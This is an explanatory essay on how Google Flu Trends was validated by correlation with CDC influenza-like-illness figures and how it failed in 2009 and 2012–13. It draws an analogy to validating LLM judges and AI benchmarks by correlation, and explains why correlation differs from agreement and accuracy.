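# Google Flu Trends and the Validation of AI Metrics by Correlation

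## How Google Flu Trends was validated, and how AI metrics are

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a public web service that estimated current flu activity from Google searches. Google launched it in 2008 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. Its engineers had shown that the estimates correlated closely with clinical figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they described the method as accurate on that basis. GFT then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in early 2013 it estimated flu activity at more than double the official figure.

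People who test AI systems now follow a similar procedure. They want a quick, cheap way to score the quality of a model's output, so they compare a candidate score with human ratings or an established ranking and declare it valid if the correlation is high. GFT may be a precedent for how this procedure can go wrong. This is an argument by analogy between the separate literatures on flu surveillance and AI measurement, so its strength depends on how similar the two practices are.

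### The figure GFT tried to predict

Most people with a fever never take a laboratory test for flu, so surveillance systems also count patients with symptoms, a category called influenza-like illness (ILI). The 2008–09 version of CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States* defines ILI as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both, and no known cause other than flu. The counts come from ILINet, which then had about 2,400 health-care providers across all 50 states, with roughly 1,300 sites reporting in any one week. Each site reports how many patients it saw and how many had ILI. CDC weights the results by state population and publishes the percentage of visits that were for ILI, which is the figure GFT tried to estimate.

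The percentage is hard to interpret on its own, so CDC compares the national figure with a baseline, which was 2.4% that season. The baseline is the average for non-flu weeks over the previous three seasons plus two standard deviations (a measure of how far values typically stray from their average). Regional baselines ran from 1.5% in New England to 4.8% in Texas and its neighbours, so a reading of 3% was well above the baseline in New England but well below it in Texas. The data are also limited because reporting is voluntary, and CDC cautions that they can show whether flu activity is rising or falling but not how many people have fallen ill.

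It is also slow. A reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday, the sites send their counts by the following Tuesday, and CDC publishes the figures that Friday. A patient who sees a doctor on the first day of the week therefore appears in the published figures twelve days later. Google aimed to shorten this delay. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), in which Google and CDC staff introduced the method, put the official delay at one to two weeks and offered estimates with a delay of about one day.

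### The 2008 model

Google Flu Trends used five years of search logs. For each of the 50 million most common US queries between 2003 and 2008, the team counted the weekly searches in each state and divided by the total number of searches in that state and week. This gave the query fraction, the share of all searches that a given query makes up. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as two.

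The team then looked for queries that tracked flu, without using any medical knowledge. They used each query alone to predict ILI in each of the nine regions for which CDC publishes figures, and scored it by the correlation between its predictions and those figures. Each region had 128 usable weeks of CDC data, from September 2003 to March 2007. For every query and region, the team fitted a line on 96 of those weeks and measured the correlation on the other 32, doing this four times so that each week was used for testing once. They averaged the resulting 36 correlations per query after applying Fisher's z, a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 1, where high correlations bunch together. Testing in nine regions guarded against chance matches, since a random query is much less likely to match the ups and downs of nine regions than of one.

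The team then added the top-ranked queries one at a time to decide how many to keep, and found that the correlation on held-out weeks peaked at 45. All 45 had some connection with flu. Eleven, for example, were about its complications, and eight were about cold and flu remedies. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu. One was "high school basketball", which made the list because its season coincides with the flu season. The fit dropped steeply after query 81, "oscar nominations". A search this wide can pick up seasonality as well as illness.

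The sum of the 45 query fractions is Q, and the final model is one line:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of doctor visits that are for ILI, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. At the low percentages that matter here, it behaves much like an ordinary logarithm, with 2% becoming −3.89 and 4% becoming −3.18. β0 sets the overall level of the estimates, and β1 sets how strongly they respond to changes in the share of flu searches. The team fitted the line to all 1,152 points from the nine regions at once, so β1 was the same for the whole country. After that, the search data were the only input, so anything that raised Q also raised the flu estimate, whether or not more people were ill.

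To validate the model, Ginsberg and colleagues held out the most recent quarter of the data, 42 weeks per region between 18 March 2007 and 11 May 2008. On those weeks the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, ranging from 0.92 to 0.99 across regions. The average on the training weeks was lower, at 0.90. The team also compared its estimates for Utah with the state's own ILI percentages and found a correlation of 0.90 over 42 weeks, although it had never fitted the model to data from a single state. Throughout the 2007–08 season, the team sent CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model. On 3 March 2008 the estimates indicated that flu in the Mid-Atlantic region had already peaked, which CDC's data later confirmed.

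This was a proper test, because the 42 weeks had played no part in choosing the queries or fitting the line. Many published models are never tested as well. But the weeks cover only the end of one flu season and the whole of the next, and neither was a pandemic. The researchers also used correlation to pick the queries, decide how many to keep, and judge the finished model. The abstract's claim that "we can accurately estimate the current level of weekly influenza activity" goes further than correlation can support. A graph for the Mid-Atlantic region does let readers compare the two curves by eye, with 95% prediction intervals around the estimates, but the main text gives no average error in percentage points.

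The Google Flu Trends (GFT) paper warned that if a pandemic strain appeared, panic among healthy people might increase searches and produce "exaggerated estimates of the ongoing ILI percentage". The recall of a popular cold remedy could also cause a false alert. The paper did not offer GFT as a replacement for traditional surveillance.

### Correlation and error

Meteorologists have been checking estimates against observations for a long time, and their vocabulary carries over. *Forecast verification*, a guide that specialists in the field maintain online, works through ten daily temperature forecasts, in degrees Celsius:

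| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observed | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |

The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation, written r, measures how close the points on a plot of forecasts against observations come to a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and for these ten days it is 0.914. Some authors report its square, R², which here is 0.84. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, replaces each temperature with its place in the order from coldest to warmest, then compares the forecast order with the observed order. For the same ten days it is about 0.92. In a ranking, a gap of one degree and a gap of six both count as one place if no other day falls between them.

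The other measures are in degrees. Bias is the average error with its sign. The ten errors add up to +8, so the forecasts ran 0.8 degrees too warm on average. Overshoots and undershoots cancel, so even very bad forecasts can have a bias of zero. Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs before averaging and gives 2.8 degrees. Root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is 3.2 degrees. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the six-degree error on the first day contributes 36 of the 100 squared degrees in the sum.

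If the forecaster had added ten degrees to every forecast, both correlations would be unchanged, but the bias and the MAE would rise to 10.8 degrees. *Forecast verification* warns that a forecast with large errors can still correlate well with the observations. For GFT, the bias and the MAE would be in percentage points of doctor visits.

### Benchmarks and LLM judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), called automated tests of this kind "a common measurement instrument". Multiple-choice questions are trivial to score. But people also want large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do many tasks that have no answer key, such as legal reasoning or advising a patient. People can grade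 these answers, but doing so is slow and expensive.

An LLM judge grades in their place. This second language model receives the question, the answer and usually a written set of criteria, and returns a score. Automatic grading, often by an LLM, is increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

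An LLM judge is thus a fast substitute for slower human raters, roughly as search queries were for the clinics of ILINet. The obvious way to validate it is to compare its ratings with human ones on cases where both exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this on a representative sample, and also checking the grader for bias and calibration. In published work the check is often a correlation, a practice older than LLMs. In 2002 *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, validated a machine-translation score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with professional human ones. The score's correlations with two groups of human judges were 0.99 and 0.96, across only five "systems", two of which were human translators.

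*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) is a recent example of how the argument usually runs. It tested whether 21 language models give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. The study paired 234 neutral questions with 2,106 versions that mention a disability, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. To validate the judge, three people rated 1,200 answers from two of the models under the same instructions. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for GPT-4o as judge, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for DeepSeek. All three exceed 0.75, which *AccessEval* describes as "confirming their reliability". The study used Qwen2.5-72B because it cost less.

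It is unclear how many data points those correlations are based on. Panda and colleagues report p-values (the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance) between 0.001 and 0.012, which fit a sample of around ten. With 1,200 answers, the p-values would be practically zero. More importantly, the headline result depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. That result is the share of questions on which the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% below the answer to the neutral one, for instance 49% for GPT-4o. A judge that ranked the answers in the same order but bunched its scores more tightly would have had the same ρ and found fewer such drops. However, Panda and colleagues also report, in an appendix, a weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.87. This measure of agreement treats larger gaps between scores as greater disagreement,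 so their evidence is not limited to the order of the scores.

Others have drawn the same conclusion from much weaker correlations. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal-court judgments, reports rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 between its LLM judge and four legal experts who reviewed 50 cases, and presents these as evidence of reliability. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that report a correlation between judge and expert, with values from 0.40 to 0.94 and a median of 0.69. There seems to be no agreed threshold. GFT's 0.97 is higher than all of these values, but the comparison somewhat favors GFT, because a curve with one large peak every winter is easier to correlate with than expert opinions of individual answers.

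Sometimes a paper reports better evidence alongside the correlation it relies on. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) bases its case for its judge's reliability on correlations of 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency over 100 answers. The same table lists the average scores. For factuality, the judge averaged 3.21 and people averaged 3.17; for fluency, the averages were 4.34 and 4.39. These averages are direct evidence that the judge's scores are at about the right level, but the paper doesn't use them as evidence.

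The reference can also be another leaderboard instead of a set of ratings. The best-known ones, Chatbot Arena and its sister Search Arena, are based on votes in which people see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that Chatbot Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that infers each contestant's strength from its wins and losses. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of AI agents that research a question on the web, uses Search Arena as its reference and reports a rank correlation of 0.94 and an ordinary correlation of 0.74 across six models. The two rankings differ only in the order of the fifth and sixth models, and with so few models that single swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94.

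Correlation is not the only check in use. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists correlations with ratings and between rankings, but also studies that count how often a judge picks the same answer or label as people do. Some papers deliberately separate the order of scores from their level. The healthcare review treats correlation and agreement as different properties that readers should interpret separately. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether LLMs can construct benchmarks, tests a new benchmark's scores as well as its ranking, because a benchmark can keep every model in order while shifting or compressing all the scores.

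Still, validation often relies mainly on a single correlation coefficient, as it did in 2009. GFT's 0.97 correctly described how closely its estimates had tracked clinic reports over 42 weeks. A judge's 0.84 likewise describes answers that people have already rated. Health officials wanted to know how much flu there was in the current week, and the users of an AI metric want to know how good a new model is, before anyone has done the slow measurement. What can they infer from such a correlation?

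## What happened from 2009 to 2015

Within six months of GFT's launch in November 2008, a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. This spring 2009 outbreak was unlike the winter flu in GFT's training data.

### The first wave of the pandemic

In late April 2009 health officials detected an outbreak in Queens, New York, and the share of doctor visits for ILI jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May. GFT's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) worked out how much illness GFT had missed. They used Serfling regression, a standard method for estimating the ILI visits expected each week without an epidemic, and added up the excess over the whole wave. The weekly excess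 totalled 10.3 percentage points in the clinics' data and 0.3 in GFT's estimates, which was 3% of the clinics' figure.

Over the same weeks R² was 0.91 (r = 0.95). GFT's estimates barely changed, but they rose and fell with the clinics' figures, which is enough for a high correlation. In the Mid-Atlantic states R² was lower, at 0.51, and GFT's estimate rose only about 0.11 points for each additional percentage point of ILI visits. New York City had its largest epidemic of the decade that spring. ILI peaked there at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while GFT's estimate peaked at 1.4%, although R² was 0.78. The comparison is rough because GFT's estimate covered the whole state and the hospital data covered only the city, but this can hardly account for a tenfold difference.

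*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) had earlier reported an r of only 0.29 for the same model in the first wave. Olson and colleagues counted the 14 weeks from 26 April to 1 August, while Cook and colleagues started on 29 March and left out the weeks of 27 April and 3 May because of "tremendous media attention". Olson and colleagues place the national peak in the first of these two weeks. With so few weeks in the sample, one high point can have a large effect on the correlation, so the omission probably explains much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.29.

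Leaving out the peak also made GFT's error look smaller. Cook and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.8 percentage points for the first wave. In the peak week the clinics reported 2.7%, and GFT's highest estimate of the wave was 1.5%, so the error that week was at least 1.2 points. Correlation alone could have made GFT look excellent or nearly useless that spring, depending on the weeks chosen. Both teams agree its estimates were too low.

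### The rest of 2009

The autumn wave was much larger, and ILI peaked at 7.7% of visits in October. Cook and colleagues found that the original model had an r of 0.912 for the whole period from late March to December, slightly better than its 0.906 in the five and a half years before the pandemic. But its RMSE tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Its estimates were 1.4 points too low on average, an error more than five times that of the six previous seasons, and they were too low in all ten US regions.

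Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and CDC, disclosed these errors. They calculated the RMSE because, they explained, correlation largely measures whether two series move at the same time. Their abstract mentions the underestimate. They still concluded that both the original model and its replacement "performed well prior to and during pH1N1" (the pandemic).

Their verdicts on the two waves seem to follow the correlation. They wrote that the original model did not perform well in the first wave, when r was 0.29 and the RMSE was 0.8 points, but did in the second, when r was 0.916 and the RMSE was 2.3 points. There is some support for this view, since flu levels were higher in the autumn, so an error of a given size mattered less, and the model's estimates peaked in the right week. Still, 2.3 points is a large typical error when the highest weekly figure of the season is 7.7%.

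The public never saw most of those autumn estimates, because Google replaced the model on 24 September. For the week beginning 20 September, CDC's figure was 4.22%. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the original model estimated 1.46% and the new one 4.25%.

### The September 2009 update

The new model used the same basic method. Google's engineers added CDC data from the first months of the pandemic and considered less common queries for inclusion. The number of queries rose from about 40 to about 160, only 11 of which were in the old model.

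The mix of searches also changed. Queries about complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", had made up 42% of the original model's search volume, and their share fell to 6%. Queries about specific symptoms such as fever rose from 6% to 39%, and general queries such as "early signs of the flu" rose from 2% to 30%. Cook and colleagues thought the original model's estimates had been too low partly because people searched less for complications during the pandemic than in earlier seasons with similar levels of ILI.

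For March to December 2009, the updated model had an r of 0.989 and an RMSE of 0.5 points. Its RMSE in the first wave was 0.1 points, but the engineers had fitted it to data from that wave, so that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform in a new one. The autumn was a better test. Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.98, the highest they report for any season, but GFT registered 74% of the excess illness. In New York City, R² was only 0.51 because the estimates ran about three weeks early, yet GFT registered 92% of the city's excess.

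With the update, Google also replaced GFT's past estimates with those the new model would have produced, which raised the share of the spring 2009 excess that GFT caught from 3% to 94%. This may be why *Google Disease Trends*, a later paper by Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues, says that GFT had been "slightly underestimating" the pandemic and that its largest national error before the 2012–13 season was 1.13 percentage points. The original model's average error between March and December 2009 was larger than that.

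Researchers who wanted the original figures had trouble finding them. Lazer and colleagues discovered that a file labelled as the updated 2009 model's results for earlier years held the 2008 model's results. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the GFT website.

### The winter of 2012–13

The updated model's national R² was 0.95 in 2010–11 and 0.88 in 2011–12. According to Copeland and colleagues, Google's engineers checked it after each season and left it unchanged because it was performing well. This conflicts with Google's later account in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), which says the company had retrained the model once a year. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) lists revisions only in 2009, 2013 and 2014, which fits the engineers' earlier account.

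GFT's estimates were already too high. Lazer and colleagues found that GFT was above CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013. In the first week of 2012, GFT's estimate was 2.86% and CDC's figure was 1.74%. There was little flu that winter, so the difference was only about one percentage point, but the estimate was almost two-thirds too high.

The next season started early, and CDC judged it moderately severe. In the week beginning 23 December 2012, CDC's figure was 6.07% and GFT's was 7.90%. CDC's figure then fell while GFT's kept rising. Three weeks later, the gap was the largest on record, with GFT at 10.56% and CDC at 4.52%. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) charted the gap using data available on 26 January and put it at 6.3 points. With the later figures, it is 6.0 points.

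Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.90 for the season, or an r of 0.95, although GFT estimated 2.68 times the true excess. A correlation over a whole season can hide a poor match at the peak. Copeland and colleagues list both series for the five weeks from 23 December to the week of 20 January, and the r calculated from those figures is −0.76. Five points are too few to say much about the model in general, but hospitals and health officials most needed to know during those weeks whether flu was getting worse, and GFT's estimates mostly moved in the wrong direction.

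In New York City, R² was 0.94, higher than the national figure, but GFT's estimate of the excess was 2.96 times the true value. In the Mid-Atlantic states, R² was 0.86 and the ratio was 2.08. Across these two areas and the country as a whole, the overestimate was larger where the correlation was higher, so someone who used correlation to decide which of the three estimates to trust would have picked the worst. The areas overlap, so this is weak evidence of any general pattern. The city's estimate was also compared with its own emergency department data, whereas Google had scaled GFT to match CDC's clinics.

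Olson and colleagues called simple correlation "inadequate" for judging GFT because correlations above 0.90 often occurred even when its estimates were far too high or too low. In GFT's estimates, 2012–13 was easily the most severe flu season in more than a decade, but in the clinics' reports it was roughly as severe as 2003–04.

### Repeating last week's figure

The simplest way to estimate this week's CDC figure is to assume that it will be the same as last week's. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) included this "naive" estimate in a comparison of GFT with the paper's own model. For the 2012–13 season, from October to May, GFT had an r of 0.926 and the naive estimate had an r of 0.924, but GFT's RMSE was 4.45 times as large as the naive estimate's.

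The table shows correlation and error for the main periods. It converts R² to r, and it converts Yang and colleagues' errors from multiples of the naive error to percentage points. "Excess" is the illness GFT estimated above the expected level, as a share of what clinics or hospitals reported. Figures are national unless marked otherwise.

| Period and estimate | r | Error or excess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
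| Sept 2003–Mar 2009, original model | 0.906 | RMSE 0.6 points | Cook and colleagues |
| Mar–Dec 2009, original model | 0.912 | RMSE 1.8 points | Cook and colleagues |
| First wave, two weeks left out, original model | 0.29 | RMSE 0.8 points | Cook and colleagues |
| First wave, from 26 April, original model | 0.95 | 3% of excess | Olson and colleagues |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 0.99 | 74% of excess | Olson and colleagues |
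| 2012–13, updated model | 0.95 | 268% of excess | Olson and colleagues |
| 2012–13, updated model, New York City | 0.97 | 296% of excess | Olson and colleagues |
| 2012–13, GFT | 0.926 | RMSE 2.22 points | Yang and colleagues |
| 2012–13, last week's CDC figure | 0.924 | RMSE 0.50 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Mar 2009–July 2015, GFT | 0.875 | RMSE 0.77 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Mar 2009–July 2015, last week's CDC figure | 0.961 | RMSE 0.35 points | Yang and colleagues |

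In 2010–11 GFT also had the higher correlation, 0.968 against 0.954, but its RMSE was about 11% larger than the naive estimate's. In 2011–12 it did worse on both measures, with a correlation of 0.833 against 0.887 and three times the RMSE. Choosing by correlation would therefore have selected the less accurate method in two of the three winters between the 2009 pandemic and Google's next revision of the model, though in 2012–13 the margin was tiny.

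Over the whole period from March 2009 to July 2015, the better method did have the higher correlation, with an r of 0.961 for the naive estimate and 0.875 for GFT. Pooling the seasons makes the difference visible because GFT's errors changed direction. Its estimates were too low in autumn 2009 and far too high in 2012–13, so the points from the two seasons do not fall on one line.

This comparison gives the naive estimate an advantage it would not have had in practice, because Yang and colleagues used CDC's final figures, and CDC revises its figures for weeks after first publishing them. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the naive estimate with whichever GFT model was current at the time, from March 2007 to August 2015, using both final and first-published figures. With CDC's final figures, the MAE was 0.20 percentage points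 for the naive estimate and 0.38 for GFT. With the figures CDC first published, where those survive, the gap was smaller, at 0.27 and 0.42. GFT's MAE was also 0.38 over only the years after the 2009 update, so the paper found no sign that the update had made GFT more accurate overall.

Timing matters too. Until CDC's Friday release, the latest official figure is a week older, whereas GFT updated its estimate every day.

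GFT's estimates also contained information that the previous week's CDC figure did not. Yang and colleagues correlated the week-to-week changes in each estimate with the changes in CDC's data. Over the whole period, the correlation was 0.71 for GFT and 0.44 for the naive estimate, which repeats the previous week's figure and so is always a week late when flu starts to rise or fall. In 2012–13, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.13. Even in GFT's worst season, searches evidently responded to changes in flu, but GFT's estimates of the level of flu were much less accurate than the previous week's CDC figure.

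Kandula and Shaman argue that GFT's reputation is worse than it deserves. They compared its errors with those in CDC's own first reports, measuring both against CDC's final figures. Outside the 2012–13 season, GFT's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first reports, and its estimates were available about a week sooner. In 2012–13, its mean squared error across the national and regional estimates was 5.85, more than ten times its value in any of the other five seasons they studied. GFT's errors were thus mostly moderate, with one very large failure after the pandemic. Its national correlation in 2012–13 was still 0.926, higher than the 0.833 of the winter before, when its RMSE was less than a quarter as large.

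### From fitting to live use

Olson and colleagues extended the original model's 42-week test period to August 2009 and compared this prospective period with the years to which Google had fitted the model. The national R² fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the updated model. The original model's estimates for New York State had an R² of 0.89 with New York City's hospital data in the fitting period and 0.03 afterwards.

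These falls in correlation were a real warning, but someone checking the updated model one season at a time would have missed it. The model's national R² was 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.90 in its four seasons of live use, but 0.73 for the period as a whole. The lower figure appears only when the seasons are combined, and by then the overestimate of 2012–13 had already happened. The correlation also did not fall everywhere, as the updated model's R² for New York City rose from 0.51 in the fitting period to 0.77 in live use.

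### The last two seasons and the end of the service

Google revised the model in August 2013, after its engineers attributed the overestimate to searches prompted by news coverage. The next winter's estimates were better but still tended to be high. Lazer and colleagues found that GFT was above CDC's figure in 23 of 31 weeks and overestimated the season's peak by about 30%. Its MAE over the first thirty weeks was 0.21 percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GFT had an r of 0.969 for 2013–14 and an RMSE of 0.35 points, almost the same as the naive estimate's. The correlation was only slightly higher than in the previous winter, but the RMSE had fallen by more than 80%.

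For 2014–15 Google introduced a model that took in CDC's reports as the season went on. It had an r of 0.986 and an RMSE of 0.33 points, against 0.937 and 0.47 for the naive estimate, so GFT finally had a clear lead on both measures. But Kandula and Shaman, who looked at regional as well as national estimates, found that the final model was not a marked improvement on earlier versions.

*Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), co-written by two members of Google's Flu Trends team, notes that correlation (r) is "not always indicative of the magnitude of error". The researchers re-ran the original GFT method on past seasons, retraining it before each one, so their figures differ from the estimates GFT published. In 2010–11, r was 0.97 and the average error was 18.0%. In 2012–13, r was slightly lower at 0.96, but the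 average error was about half as large, at 9.5%. In 2011–12, r was still 0.92, but the average error was 33.1%.

The paper appeared on 3 August 2015. On 20 August, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would stop maintaining the public website. It would instead give its search data directly to specialists, including the CDC, Columbia University's school of public health, and Boston Children's Hospital with Harvard, so that they could build their own models. Google left the past estimates online for anyone to download. The announcement gave no reason for the change and did not mention GFT's errors. Kandula and Shaman suggest that GFT's reputation for overestimating flu may have contributed, but Google has never confirmed this.

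## The view that correlation was the wrong test

In the winter of 2012–13, GFT's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the clinics' figures, yet they put the season's excess illness at 2.68 times its true size. Olson and colleagues see nothing odd in this, because correlation does not measure accuracy. They accept that correlations are useful for assessing GFT, but object that a correlation shows only how far two series correspond in relative terms, not the nature of the relationship. Medical statisticians had been making the same objection for decades.

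### Correlation and agreement

In medicine, the problem comes up whenever a new instrument might replace an established one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, complained that nearly everyone was comparing instruments with "a totally inappropriate method, the correlation coefficient". In their example, Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, in litres per minute, using a large meter and a mini version. The correlation between the two meters' readings was 0.94.

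Bland and Altman then subtracted one reading from the other for each person. The differences averaged only 2.1 litres per minute, but their standard deviation was 38.8. For about 95% of people, the two meters could be expected to differ by up to almost 80 litres per minute in either direction. Bland and Altman judged differences that large unacceptable for clinical use, given that most of the readings were between 350 and 650.

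Correlation is high when the points lie close to any straight line, but two instruments agree only when the points lie close to the line of equality, where both readings are the same. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double layer of fat. If one doctor records the caliper reading and another records half of it, their figures correlate perfectly, but their records are not interchangeable. Bland and Altman also cite two methods of estimating a newborn's gestational age, which had a correlation of 0.85. For babies estimated at 35 weeks by one method, the other gave anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks.

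They add that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated, so a statistically significant correlation is unsurprising. This point has some force for GFT, since Google had picked 45 queries out of 50 million for their correlation with the clinics' figures. The held-out weeks usefully showed that the relationship was real, but estimates that correlate with the clinics' figures can still be too high or too low.

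Bland and Altman attributed the popularity of correlation largely to imitation. Textbooks showed it next to the kind of scatter plot researchers draw to compare two instruments, researchers copied published papers, and some referees complained when a paper left it out.

### What correlation leaves out

The correlation coefficient r does not detect errors of level because of how it is calculated. It is the covariance of the two series (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every estimate moves the mean by the same amount, so the deviations do not change. Multiplying every estimate by a positive constant multiplies both the covariance and the estimates' standard deviation by that constant, so the constant cancels. The value of r is therefore the same for the estimates x, 2x, x + 10 and 0.05x.

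Rank correlation is even less sensitive, because it depends only on the order of the values. If the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the estimates are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the rank correlation is 1, while r is 0.76. An LLM judge that scored everything between 9.0 and 9.9 could have the same rank correlation with human ratings as a judge that used the whole scale.

It is possible to work out exactly how much of the error r covers. Let x be the estimates and y the true values, with means x̄ and ȳ and standard deviations s_x and s_y (dividing by n, not n − 1). The mean of any set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. For the errors x − y, this gives

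MSE = (x̄ − ȳ)² + Var(x − y)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE. The variance of a difference is s_x² + s_y² − 2·r·s_x·s_y, which is the same as (s_x − s_y)² + 2·s_x·s_y·(1 − r). Therefore

MSE = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2·s_x·s_y·(1 − r)

The first term is the squared bias. The second is large when the estimates vary much more or much less than the truth. Only the third contains r. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi and Salam, 2000) proposed this split to replace the usual practice of checking simulations by correlation and regression. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) uses it to diagnose models of river flow.

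Suppose the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and each estimate is double the true value. The correlation is perfect (r = 1), but the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the MSE is 55/5 = 11. The difference between the means (6 and 3) contributes 9, the difference between the standard deviations (2.83 and 1.41) contributes 2, and the third term is zero because r = 1.

Correlation isn't always this misleading. The ten temperature forecasts in the first section have an MSE of 10, with 0.6 from the bias, 2.7 from the difference in spread and 6.7 from the third term, which contains r. That term accounts for two-thirds of the error, so r is a fair guide to those forecasts.

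GFT in 2012–13 was much closer to the doubled example. Olson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weekly figures and found that GFT's estimate rose by 1.91 points for every point in the clinics' data. The slope was 2.29 in the Mid-Atlantic states and 2.63 in New York City. Gupta and colleagues note that the slope of such a line equals r multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so with an r of 0.95, a slope of 1.91 means that GFT's estimates were spread about twice as widely as the clinics' figures. In spring 2009 the slope for New York City had been 0.05. The city's R² was 0.78 in that period and 0.94 in 2012–13. Most people would call both correlations strong, but GFT barely responded to changes in the clinics' figures in the first period and exaggerated them by a factor of more than two and a half in the second.

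The decomposition also explains how, in Yang and colleagues' comparison, GFT could have almost the same correlation that winter as the previous week's CDC figure but an RMSE more than four times as large. The previous week's figure is CDC's own series moved by a week, so its mean and spread are nearly right and almost all its error is in the third term. That error implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for CDC's figures. If GFT's standard deviation was twice that, its third term, the only one that depends on correlation, was about 0.5, or roughly a tenth of its MSE of 4.9. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies whose dates differ slightly.

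Correlation and accuracy go together while a model is being fitted, which is partly why correlation looks like a better measure of accuracy than it is. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, makes the bias zero and chooses the slope that gives the smallest squared error. The MSE is then s_y²(1 − r²), so on the fitting data a higher r always means a smaller error. On new data the bias may not be zero and the slope may not be the best one, so a higher r does not guarantee a smaller error. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat r² as a potential score, which a model reaches only if the other components of its error are at their best values. The relationship is approximate for GFT, because Google fitted its line to logits, but in effect r showed how accurate GFT could have been with the right line.

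### Dependence on the weeks chosen

The correlation between Bland and Altman's two meters was 0.94 for the whole group, 0.88 among people whose reading was below 500 litres per minute, and 0.90 among those above 500. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each subgroup than in the whole group. The correlation is lower in each subgroup because the people in it have more similar readings.

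A formula gives the size of this effect when the points scatter evenly around a straight line. In the full data, the line accounts for a share r² of the variance and the scatter accounts for 1 − r². Take a subset in which the true values have only k times the original standard deviation. The line's part shrinks to r²k² and the scatter stays the same, so the new correlation is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

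With r = 0.95 and a quarter of the original spread, r′ is about 0.61, even though the typical distance from the line is unchanged. Psychologists call this range restriction and usually use the formula in reverse, to estimate r from r′. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers do this to judge an admission test when they have later results only for the students who were admitted.

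Weekly flu figures vary more in a season with a high peak, which tends to raise the correlation of any estimate that roughly follows them. When the previous week's figure is used as the estimate, the correlation fell in the mild winter of 2011–12 and recovered in 2012–13, although the method was the same. GFT's correlation also fell and recovered, even though its largest error came in 2012–13, and some of that recovery was probably due to there being more flu.

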